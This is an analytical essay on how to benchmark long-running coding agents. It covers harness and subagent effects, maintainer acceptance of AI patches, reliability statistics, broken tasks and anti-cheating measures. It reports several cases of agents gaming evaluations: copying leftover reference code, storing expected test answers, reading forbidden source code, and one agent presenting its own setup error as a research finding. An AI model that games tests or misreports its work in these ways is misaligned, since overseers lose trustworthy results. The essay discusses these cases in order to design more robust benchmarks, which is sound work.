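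Results from long benchmarks don't always agree with each other either. On FrontierSWE, another set of large engineering projects, GLM-5.2 was less than a point behind Opus 4.8. FrontierSWE uses a "dominance score" instead of the share of tasks solved, so the two results may be compatible. The version that Desai and colleagues describe had 17 tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* page describes a later version, from September 2026, with 34 tasks and up to 20 hours for each.

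The newest models score so high on the easiest benchmarks that there is almost no room left to show a difference. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2% on SWE-bench Verified, Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% and Kimi K3 at 93.4%. In Moonshot's *Kimi K3* comparison, Kimi K3 scored 42% on SWE-Marathon, Sol 39% and Fable 5 35%. This doesn't prove that the ranking reverses, because 20 tasks are too few to reliably separate scores this close, and Fable 5 fell back to another model on 35% of the tasks. But all three models failed more than half of these larger projects, and their SWE-bench Verified scores gave no indication of that.

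Floyd also forecast that through the end of 2026, the best open-weight model would trail the best closed model by at least ten points on SWE-Marathon or its successor. In Moonshot's July comparison, Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored slightly higher than the three newer closed models in the table. That closed the gap that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 had illustrated a month earlier, though later closed models could reopen it.

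## Does the distinction matter if models are always used with a harness?

Developers always use coding models with a harness, and often with subagents. They want working code, whichever part of the system produced it. A test that removes subagents and retries measures a setup that hardly any customer uses. On this view, the score for the whole system is the one that counts, and it makes no sense to mark an agent down for help that its users will also have.

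Delegation is also a skill. A lead agent has to identify which parts of a task are independent, describe each job to a subagent that has none of the history, and recognise a bad result when it comes back. The lead agent that left Lua's libraries unconnected lacked this skill, and subagents that were better at coding might not have saved the project. DecisionBench, which Gorinova and colleagues cite, measures delegation directly by testing how well an agent hands out subtasks to a pool of other models, though not in coding specifically.

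Gorinova and colleagues argue that the system is the right thing to measure. They agree that end-to-end scores reflect real use, but they oppose using only those scores and crediting the result to the model. If a leaderboard lists one model at 65% and another at 70%, each in its own harness, the difference is between two combinations of model and harness.

They also complain that a single score can't show which component did the work. Suppose their own system, NS2, delivers a broken feature. The product-manager agent may have split the request badly, the engineering agent may have written bad code, the tests may have been too weak, or the reviewer may have approved work it should have sent back. The result is the same failure in each case, and to find the cause a developer has to change one component at a time and rerun tasks that can take hours. Software engineers solved a similar problem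 by testing the parts of a program as well as the whole, and Gorinova and colleagues want the same for agents. In the meantime, they want every leaderboard entry to list its model, harness version, environment and dataset version, and to include at least one comparison in which something other than the model changes. (All six authors work at Tessl, a company that has published tests of its own add-ons for coding agents, so they have a commercial interest in measuring components.)

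### What the user has to supply

People do use whole systems, as the objection says, but a customer's system differs from the one on the leaderboard. Gorinova and colleagues list five parts of a system: the tasks, the agents that do them, the environment they work in, the context they receive (such as instructions and specifications), and the feedback on their work. A customer who buys a coding agent gets the agent, but most of the other parts have to come from the customer's own project.

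For a score to carry over unchanged, the user needs the same harness, checks as good as the benchmark's, and tasks that split up in the same way. The harness is the easiest to match because anyone can install Claude Code or Codex, although a leaderboard entry may use a version tuned for the benchmark. Tasks are harder to match. A team of agents that does well on twelve unrelated web pages may do badly on changing a shop's currency, where the tax and refund code both depend on how the shop stores prices. Good checks can be even harder to get, because no ready-made test suite exists for a program that only the user has.

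### Choosing an agent for a shop with no tests

Suppose a benchmark shows each agent its test results and lets it repair its work once. Agent A gets 80% of changes right on the first attempt and repairs three quarters of its failures. Agent B gets 85% right first time but repairs only half of its failures. The owner of an online shop whose code has no tests wants to know which agent to use.

The success rate for one change is

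$$s = p + (1 - p)\,d\,r$$

where $p$ is the success rate at the first attempt, $d$ is the share of wrong changes that the checks detect, and $r$ is the share of detected failures that the agent repairs. On the benchmark $d$ is 1, and in the shop it is 0.

| | With the benchmark's tests | With no tests |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A, one change | 95% | 80% |
| Agent B, one change | 92.5% | 85% |
| Agent A, ten changes in a row | 60% | 11% |
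| Agent B, ten changes in a row | 46% | 20% |

Agent A does better than the other agent on the benchmark but worse in the shop. The two are equally good when the checks detect two thirds of the wrong changes, so A is the better choice only when the checks detect more than that. The figures for ten changes assume that one wrong change ruins the result, as in the compounding formula.

In a real shop, the agent can write its own tests and the owner can try out the checkout, which raises $d$ above zero. But an agent that has misunderstood how to round prices will probably write a test with the same misunderstanding.

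This example applies most directly to benchmarks that provide test feedback, such as StaminaBench, or another exact standard, such as ProgramBench's reference programs. SWE-bench hides its scoring tests from agents, so they get less help. It has a different problem, since users may reject some code that passes the tests.

### Would maintainers merge the patches?

In March 2026, METR published a study of how well passing SWE-bench Verified predicts whether maintainers would accept a patch into their project. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches and decided whether they would merge each one. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, and METR didn't tell them which patches came from people.

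The maintainers accepted 68% of the 47 human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score and divided the AI acceptance rates by it. The adjusted rates averaged about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests, even allowing for inconsistency in their decisions.

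The five models passed the tests in 265 of 475 attempts, or 56%. Subtracting 35 points leaves 21%, so the maintainers would merge a little under 40% of the passing AI patches, compared with 68% of the human ones. The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. By the usual formula, its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 18 and 30 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty, but the gap is large at either end.

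Some rejections were a matter of taste. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to being ready to merge, so they must have rejected some over minor problems. But METR got a similar result with a looser standard that accepted any patch rated above 80%. Some AI patches also had more serious faults, such as failing to fix the reported problem or breaking other code.

Higher benchmark scores didn't reliably lead maintainers to accept more patches either. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 issues and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's patches. Opus 4 had still improved, because many of its rejected patches now fell short only on code quality. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on a similar number of issues (61 and 63), but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

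The study doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. A user with a demanding reviewer might get better work from the same agent than the benchmark harness did, so a benchmark score can be too low for some users and too high for others. METR also used only one harness, the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and newer models may do better.

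METR's earlier *Research Update*, from August 2025, gives more detail on what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked in a basic harness on 18 issues from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers read 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR roughly estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes on average to fix a passing patch, compared with the average of 1.3 hours that the maintainers had spent on the original work.

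A fuller harness could catch several of these faults, such as code that breaks NS2's strict style rules or falls short of its minimum test coverage. That supports the case for judging whole systems, and METR says its own result isn't an upper limit. But both projects were large and mature, with high standards, and a small company might have been happy to use some of the patches unchanged. An agent with a given benchmark score can therefore be good enough for one user but not for another.

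Everyday use also provides evidence, although it is harder to interpret. Gorinova and colleagues cite research by Li, Zhang and Hassan on 456,000 changes that agents proposed to 61,000 software projects. Acceptance rates ranged from 35% to 64%, while headline scores on SWE-bench Verified were above 70%. The tasks were different, and projects reject changes for many reasons unrelated to quality. People may also have helped with some of the accepted changes.

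### Epoch AI tries to hand over its own work

Epoch AI has tested much newer models on tasks from its staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards Epoch sets for human employees. They don't take this to mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it, and someone would still have to find and fix the mistakes.

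In the next round, published in November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. A top place on the index was therefore not enough to show that Epoch could hand the work to a model.

Much of this work isn't coding, and in October the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that call for judgement. The tests are therefore only indirect evidence about coding agents. But one of the October failures shows what can happen when no test exists. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models, and it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Because the experiment still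 produced numbers, the agent got no error message, and someone who understood the experiment had to spot the mistake.

Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. For this task, it doesn't matter to Epoch how much of the work the harness did, because it tested the agent on the kind of chart it needs, against its own standards.

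### Three uses of a score

How much the distinction matters depends on how the score will be used. A company choosing a coding agent needs a score for the product it will install. A model's result in a harness tuned for a leaderboard is a poor substitute, since the harness alone can move some scores by 20 points. The most useful evidence is a trial on the company's own tasks, judged by its own reviewers, that includes the time they spend on corrections. An agent that leaves 26 minutes of repairs on a 1.3-hour job may be well worth having, as long as the reviewer can find the faults.

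Estimating the most a model can do instead requires the strongest harness available. Someone assessing whether a model could help with a cyberattack, for example, should assume that a determined attacker will add subagents, retries and good tests. Testing without them would make the model look safer than it is.

When METR measures time horizons, it picks the harness for each model on practice tasks that are separate from the scored ones, because choosing the harness that did best on the scored tasks would partly reward luck. But METR says it looks for an "appropriate" harness, which may not be the strongest. Even a score from the strongest known harness is only a lower bound on what the model can do, since someone may build a better one. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents did worse on messier ones, so a long time horizon is not a forecast of how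 an agent will do in a particular company.

A claim that an agent can work unattended needs evidence that its support will be available without a person present, or that the agent can work without that support. A company with thorough automatic tests may be able to show the first, because the tests run without supervision. A company without such tests can rely only on the second, so it needs results from runs without test feedback. For that company, GLM-5's 4.5 turns on StaminaBench without test feedback would be a much better guide than its 57.0 turns with it.

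Human review counts as support too. If a maintainer corrects an agent's patches before merging them, the project's good record reflects the work of both, so it is weak evidence of what the agent would do alone. Subagents are different, because a product that starts its own subagents will also start them when it runs unattended. Their work doesn't weaken a claim about the product's reliability, but it is a reason not to make the same claim about the lead agent's model in another harness.

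## How should a benchmark test sustained multi-step execution?

A benchmark of sustained work needs tasks that are long by all four earlier checks, from the length of the chain to the damage an unnoticed mistake can do. SlopCodeBench, SWE-Marathon and SpecBench each meet part of this requirement.

### Five rules for designing the tasks

If a benchmark asks agents to build the software for an online shop in ten stages, each stage should start from the agent's own code from the previous stage. If every stage started from a clean reference copy, ten passes would show only that the agent can do ten separate jobs, not that it can build on its own decisions. A comparison group should start stage eight from a correct reference program. If agents pass stage eight 70% of the time from the reference program and 40% of the time from their own code, the gap comes from what they built earlier, since the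 request is the same.

A benchmark should give the agent requests one at a time, because a large finished program doesn't prove that the agent worked through a long series of steps. In Yang and colleagues' ProgramBench runs, GPT-5.4 typically wrote nearly all of its program in a single turn, and in 39.5% of runs it never changed an existing file. It completed no tasks this way, but when an agent can find out every requirement at the start, even a big project can consist of some research followed by one long piece of writing. If the agent is building software for a shop and the owner first mentions foreign currencies at stage six, the agent has to revise a design it chose without knowing about them. Every agent should get the same requests in the same order, and the requests shouldn't reveal the design. StaminaBench shows that software can generate such change requests automatically.

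Hidden tests should combine features from different stages. In one test, a customer might pay in euros with a discount code, then return one of three items after the exchange rate has changed. Separate tests for currencies, discounts and refunds could all pass even if the shop gets this refund wrong. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a critique of that benchmark, suggests going further and testing whether other software that depends on the program still runs. Carlini's compiler was tested this way when it had to build the Linux kernel.

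The benchmark should also plant faults for the agent to notice and repair. Between stages four and five, it could change the rounding rule in the agent's code or put a false statement in its notes file. Without planted faults, an agent that makes no mistakes gets a perfect score without showing that it could recover from one. *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026) does something similar outside coding by planting a memory entry that contradicts the reliable information in the agent's workspace and recording which of the two the agent follows. Some runs should have no planted fault, to catch agents that "repair" working code. Planted faults may be easier to fix than an agent's own, because the agent doesn't hold the mistaken belief that would have produced them.

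Finally, the agent should get no feedback from the scoring tests in the main condition, because otherwise a high score might only mean that it is good at fixing faults found for it. For the same reason, the next request should arrive whether or not the last stage was correct. The agent can still write and run any number of its own tests.

*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* instead recommends showing agents at least some of the test results, because software engineers usually work with tests. But engineers seldom have tests for a feature they are still building, and an agent that sees detailed results can store the expected answers, as one did in SpecBench's compiler task. Test feedback is still worth studying in a separate condition.

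### Eight conditions for each model

Researchers can measure how much of a score comes from support by running each model on the same tasks in all eight combinations of a minimal or full harness, with or without subagents, and with or without test feedback.

The minimal harness still needs a simple way to shorten old context and must handle every type of input the tasks use, or the tasks won't be possible. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, a collection of 82 hard tasks from many benchmarks, compared the text-only harness Terminus 2 with harnesses that can show a model images. Where their results differed, the image-capable harnesses did better by 12 to 1 on tasks that depended on seeing a picture, while Terminus 2 was slightly ahead on the rest, 39 to 37.

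For the conditions with subagents, the only addition to the minimal harness should be a tool that starts another copy of the same agent. Everything else has to stay fixed. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) lists five things that can differ between two runs: the harness, the user's configuration of it, the model, the tasks, and who answers the agent's questions.

The success rates below are invented, for two imaginary models.

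| Harness | Subagents | Test feedback | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | No | No | 12% | 34% |
| Minimal | Yes | No | 14% | 35% |
| Full | No | No | 20% | 40% |
| Full | Yes | No | 22% | 41% |
| Minimal | No | Yes | 30% | 50% |
| Minimal | Yes | Yes | 32% | 51% |
| Full | No | Yes | 58% | 60% |
| Full | Yes | Yes | 68% | 61% |

A main effect is the average change from switching one thing on, across all four combinations of the other two. For Model X, the main effect of the full harness is

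$$\frac{(20-12) + (22-14) + (58-30) + (68-32)}{4} = 20 \text{ points}$$

The same calculation gives 30 points for feedback and 4 for subagents. For Model Y, the main effects are 8 points for the harness, 18 for feedback and 1 for subagents.

An interaction means that the effect of one thing depends on another. The full harness adds 8 points to Model X's score without feedback and an average of 32 points with it, so the interaction is 24 points. The 20-point main effect is the average of 8 and 32, so it doesn't describe the harness's effect either with or without feedback. The interaction could arise because the full harness is good at organising repairs, which helps only if something reveals the faults. Subagents add 2 points in every condition except the last, where they add 10.

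A leaderboard would probably show only the last row, where X leads by 7 points. Without feedback, Y leads by about 20 points in either harness. As with the two agents for the online shop, the better choice depends on how good the user's own tests are.

Testing all eight conditions shows how the elements interact. Changing one element at a time, as the acoustics benchmark does, would save money by needing only four conditions here, but it would miss those interactions. Starting from Model X's 12%, the full harness alone adds 8 points, subagents alone add 2, and feedback alone adds 18. Adding these gains to the 12% predicts 40% with everything switched on, but the table shows 68%.

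Another common shortcut is to test only a balanced half of the conditions, made up of the three with only the harness, feedback or subagents switched on and the one with all three on. For Model X, this would put the effect of subagents at 16 points instead of 4, because these four conditions can't separate that effect from the interaction between harness and feedback.

In practice, the effect of a harness can depend on the model. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that EPAM's harness solved 95 more of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks than SWE-agent when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 51 more when both used Claude 4 Sonnet. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the same change of model improved the score more than twice as much in the pi harness as in OpenCode or Hermes, a larger difference than variation between repeated runs would explain.

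*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) attributes 88% of the variation in ability on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard to the model, 8% to the harness and 4% to the particular pairing. These percentages depend on which agents are on the leaderboard. If a leaderboard includes both weak and very strong models, the model will account for most of the variation, even if changing the harness makes a big difference to some of them.

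With 100 tasks per condition and success rates near 50%, the 95% interval is about ±7 points for a main effect and ±14 points for an interaction calculated as above. (Comparing the conditions task by task would narrow both.) The interaction's margin is twice as wide because an interaction is the difference between two effects, each measured on half the runs. Halving the margin would take four times as many tasks. A study of this size could detect Model X's 24-point interaction but not Model Y's 4-point one. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares models and harnesses on medical tasks, also repeats each combination and reports the variation between identical runs separately, which makes it harder to mistake chance for an interaction.

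### What to report besides a pass rate

Suppose two agents each complete all ten stages in 40% of their runs. The first fails the first stage in 58% of runs and rarely fails after that. The second fails in about 9% of its remaining runs at each stage. If these patterns continued, the first agent would complete twenty stages in about 38% of runs and the second in about 16%.

A survival curve shows this difference. It plots $S_i$, the share of runs in which every stage up to stage $i$ was correct. The failure rate at stage $i$, among runs that were correct until then, is

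$$h_i = 1 - \frac{S_i}{S_{i-1}}$$

with $S_0 = 1$. As with METR's data, a falling failure rate can simply mean that the hard tasks have already failed, so the benchmark should also show the curve for each task or group of similar tasks. If a server crashes through no fault of the agent, the run should drop out of the calculation from that stage on and not count as a failure.

The survival curve counts only runs that have been correct at every stage so far, so it can't rise when an agent repairs an earlier mistake. The benchmark should also report how many runs are correct at each stage, regardless of earlier mistakes. If 40% of runs were correct at every stage through stage ten and 55% are correct at stage ten, then 15% went wrong and recovered.

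Planted faults give a more direct measure of recovery. Researchers can record how often the agent notices the fault, how often it then repairs the cause, and how many stages pass before the repair. The first two are the detection and repair rates from the example of the shop with no tests, except that here the agent must detect the fault itself. An agent that seldom notices faults needs better checks, but they will help little if it seldom repairs the faults it finds.

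Repeated runs show whether an agent is consistent. One useful score is the chance that all of $k$ runs of the same task succeed. An agent that always passes 80% of tasks and always fails the rest has an 80% chance of passing a random task five times out of five. An agent that passes every task 80% of the time has a chance of $0.8^5$, or 33%. Their ordinary pass rates are identical, but the owner of the first agent can learn which jobs to give it. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

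$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. With eight successes in ten runs and $k = 3$, it is 56/120, or 47%. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. Many benchmarks instead report the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, which is useful when something can pick out the good run. It goes up with more attempts, whereas the chance that all of them succeed goes down.

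The cost of a completed task should include the failed runs. If each run costs $10 and half of them succeed, a completed task costs $20. An agent that costs $15 per run and succeeds 90% of the time is cheaper, at about $17 per completed task, even before counting the cost of finding and cleaning up failures. On Harbor-Index, six open-weight models solved almost as many tasks in Terminus 2 as in Claude Code (26 versus 28), but they wrote more tokens (about 21 million versus 15 million).

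### Why a 99% claim takes 299 runs

Suppose an agent completes every run in a test. How many runs would there have to be before its maker could say that it succeeds at least 95% of the time? If the true success rate were exactly 95%, $n$ independent runs would all succeed with probability $0.95^n$. This falls below 5% at 59 runs, so 59 runs without a failure support the claim with 95% confidence. For any success rate $R$, the number needed is the first whole number at or above

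$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln R}$$

One failure raises it considerably.

| Success rate to support | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The benchmark's maker has to set the number of runs and the number of failures allowed before testing starts. Otherwise, they could keep adding runs until the results looked good.

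An agent has to be much more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing such a test. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time completes 299 runs without a failure only 5% of the time, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time does so 74% of the time.

METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take almost the same number, around 300 tasks in each band of task length. But these would be 300 highly diverse tasks, not 300 runs, because tasks that are too similar may not include the kind that would make the agent fail in actual use.

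Running ten tasks thirty times each doesn't solve this problem. Suppose every repeat of a task has the same outcome as the first. Then 300 successful runs contain only ten independent results, and ten successes support a success rate of just 74%. In practice, repeats agree often but not always. If $m$ tasks each have $k$ runs, and the outcomes of two runs of the same task have a correlation of $\rho$, the runs are worth about

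$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests agents on private code from real companies, so they are unlikely to have seen the solutions. Its 640 scored runs cover eight combinations of model and harness on ten tasks, so each combination has eight runs per task, or 80 in total. If the correlation between runs of the same task were 0.5, those 80 runs would give about as much information as 18 independent ones, and even a thousand runs per task would be equivalent to only 20. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code resolved the task in 38.8% of its runs. The margin of error on that result is about 11 points on either side if all 80 runs are treated as independent, and about 23 points if they are equivalent to 18 independent runs.

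Repeated runs show how consistent an agent is on those ten tasks, and the all-of-$k$ score requires them. With a fixed budget, it usually makes sense to run each task a few times and use the rest on more tasks. The stages of a single run can't replace those additional tasks. Sixty correct stages in one project all build on the same early decisions, so they don't show how often the agent makes good early decisions.

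Even different tasks can provide less information than their number suggests. *Coding Agents Have Converged* estimates that, for the top ten systems on SWE-bench Verified, the effective number of tasks is about a third of the 500. It also compared 29 pairs of systems ranked next to each other and found no reliable difference within any pair.

### Paying for the runs

Mantell and Stewart report that one of the largest MirrorCode runs cost $2,600. At that price, 299 runs would cost about $777,000 for one model in one condition. Few organisations could pay for that in all eight conditions, so it makes sense to run the eight conditions on a smaller set of tasks and keep the large sample for the condition that the claim is about.

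Ruling out a weak agent takes far fewer runs than confirming a reliable one. If the test allows no failures, it can stop at the first failure, which for an agent that succeeds 80% of the time comes on the fifth run on average.

Careful task selection can also reduce the number of tasks needed to compare agents. Bulut found that 25 tasks, chosen to suit each agent's estimated ability, gave results that correlated at 0.98 with those from the full benchmark. That is enough to rank agents, but 25 tasks are too few to show how often rare failures happen, so they can't support a claim of 99% reliability. A shortened test also can't measure anything that the full benchmark doesn't.

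### How Harbor-Index separated hard tasks from broken ones

A benchmark with very hard tasks tends to collect broken ones, because no agent can solve those either. Harbor-Index started with 6,627 candidate tasks from 54 benchmarks. Its makers used these steps to narrow them down:

1. They ran three frontier models in two harnesses, three times each, and kept the 1,311 tasks that the agents solved in at most six of the 18 runs.
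2. An AI auditor read the instructions, tests, reference solution and logs of each remaining task. It rejected tasks whose tests required something that the instructions didn't state or imply, and tasks that were hard only because of details such as an exact error message. This left 307.
3. Fourteen reviewers with experience in the relevant fields checked these again, and a panel of three chose 100.
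4. Reviewers repaired the faults that further AI audits found, and dropped the tasks they couldn't repair. This left 82.

About a third of the hardest tasks that people reviewed were broken. One needed simulated events that never happened, so every run timed out. Another passed agents that wrote in the expected value without computing anything. In FeatureBench, which has agents restore deleted code, the original code was still in the agent's container, and some of the stronger models copied it.

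Widely used benchmarks may not have sound tests either. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, and a review by software engineers found 249.

Broken tasks can make a score too high as well as too low. The best scores had already reached 80.3%, so the roughly 30% of tasks that are broken cannot all lack a passing solution. Some have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix can pass. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' version histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

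Harbor-Index still had some wrong results after its repairs. An AI judge reviewed 1,414 runs and found 39 that had failed because of a faulty test or infrastructure, and nine that had passed by exploiting the tests. That is about 3% of all runs, which is low enough for comparing agents that solve less than 30% of the tasks but far too high for measuring 99% reliability. METR points out that if faulty tasks capped every model's score at 98%, the estimated 99% horizon of every model would be zero. Even if 1% of tasks were broken, a perfect agent would have only a 5% chance of passing 299 tasks in a row.

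Harbor-Index also doesn't measure reliability in general, because it deliberately selects tasks that agents usually fail. Its time limits are another problem for measuring long work. For tasks that at least one model solved, the limit is 1.2 to 1.5 times the fastest model's time. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on about 11% of tasks, and the open-weight models on 31% to 46%. Terminal-Bench defends the limits by arguing that users want fast agents, but a slow agent that would have finished correctly gets the same score as one that would have failed anyway. On ProgramBench, by contrast, agents chose to submit their work in 98.1% of runs, so the six-hour limit seldom decided the result.

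### Can anyone solve ProgramBench?

When ProgramBench appeared in May 2026, none of the nine models tested completed any of its 200 tasks. A score of zero could mean that the tasks are either very hard or impossible.

Yang and colleagues argue that every task is solvable because the tests check only behaviour that the agent can observe by running the reference program, which it can do any number of times. They also checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used a command or option missing from the documentation. They didn't have people attempt the tasks, but they guess that an average one would take a person or team days, weeks or even months.

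*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* offers a counterexample. One ProgramBench task is to rebuild seqtk, a program for working with biological sequences. The hidden tests use two commands that the documentation given to the agent doesn't mention. An agent could in theory find them by trying random words, but that has little to do with programming skill. If the example is right, Yang and colleagues' review missed at least one case.

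A reader of the critique raised a weaker objection, that the reference program fails about a tenth of the tests in one task. ProgramBench excludes those tests from the score, so they don't make the task harder to pass.

GPT-5.5 completed a first task about a week after the launch, according to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), an interview with John Yang. The benchmark is therefore not entirely impossible. But the task was cmatrix, a terminal animation program that Yang calls one of the easiest, so this result doesn't show that an agent could complete seqtk or FFmpeg.

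If an agent must pass every test, even rare unfair tests matter. A typical ProgramBench task has 770 tests. If one test in a thousand were unfair, and the unfair ones were spread at random, only about 46% of such tasks would have none. The average share of tests passed would hardly change, but that average can hide a serious bug, since a program that fails a single test may be useless. The average can also count the same behaviour several times, so Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a 50-task set built on the same idea as ProgramBench, removes duplicate tests. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* suggests giving important tests more weight. A benchmark could also require agents to pass every essential test and report an average for the rest.

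The usual proof that a task is solvable is a solution by a person who had the same information as the agent. This proof is impractical to get for tasks that take months. Yang says in the interview that he couldn't write FFmpeg from scratch in a month, but that a model perhaps could. Benchmarks limited to tasks that a person has completed alone would leave out much of the work that would test the strongest agents.

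Two weaker kinds of evidence together come close to proving that an agent could pass all the hidden tests using only the permitted information. The first is a reference program that passes every test. This shows that the tests can all be passed by one program, but not that an agent could find out what they require, because whoever wrote the program may have known more than the agent does. The second is that each hidden test has been passed by at least one agent with only the permitted information, even if no single agent passed them all. If every agent fails a test, a human reviewer can trace it back to the documentation or remove it. This method can still miss an unfair test if an agent remembers the original program from its training. People could also attempt a sample of the tasks with the help of AI systems, which would take much less time than working alone.

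### Taking away the chance to cheat

In an early version of ProgramBench, agents had internet access but were told not to look up the source code. Nine AI judges read the log of each run. For the three stronger of the four models tested, a majority of the judges found cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, but the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks. On one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of third-party packages that the program used, and five of the nine judges called this cheating.

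Yang and colleagues cut off internet access and stopped agents from reading the reference program's file. Their scoring software also deletes any copies of that file before the tests run. These measures don't depend on anyone judging the agent's intentions. However, cutting off internet access makes the tasks less realistic, because programmers normally look things up online. A long-horizon benchmark could restore some of that realism by offering an offline copy of general documentation, without giving away the answer.

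No benchmark can rule out every shortcut, so it is useful to measure how often an agent takes one. *ImpossibleBench* does this with coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. An agent can pass such a task only by ignoring the instructions, so every pass is a sign of reward hacking. Mixing a few of these tasks in with ordinary ones and scoring them separately would help show whether an agent with a good pass rate can be trusted to do the work unsupervised.
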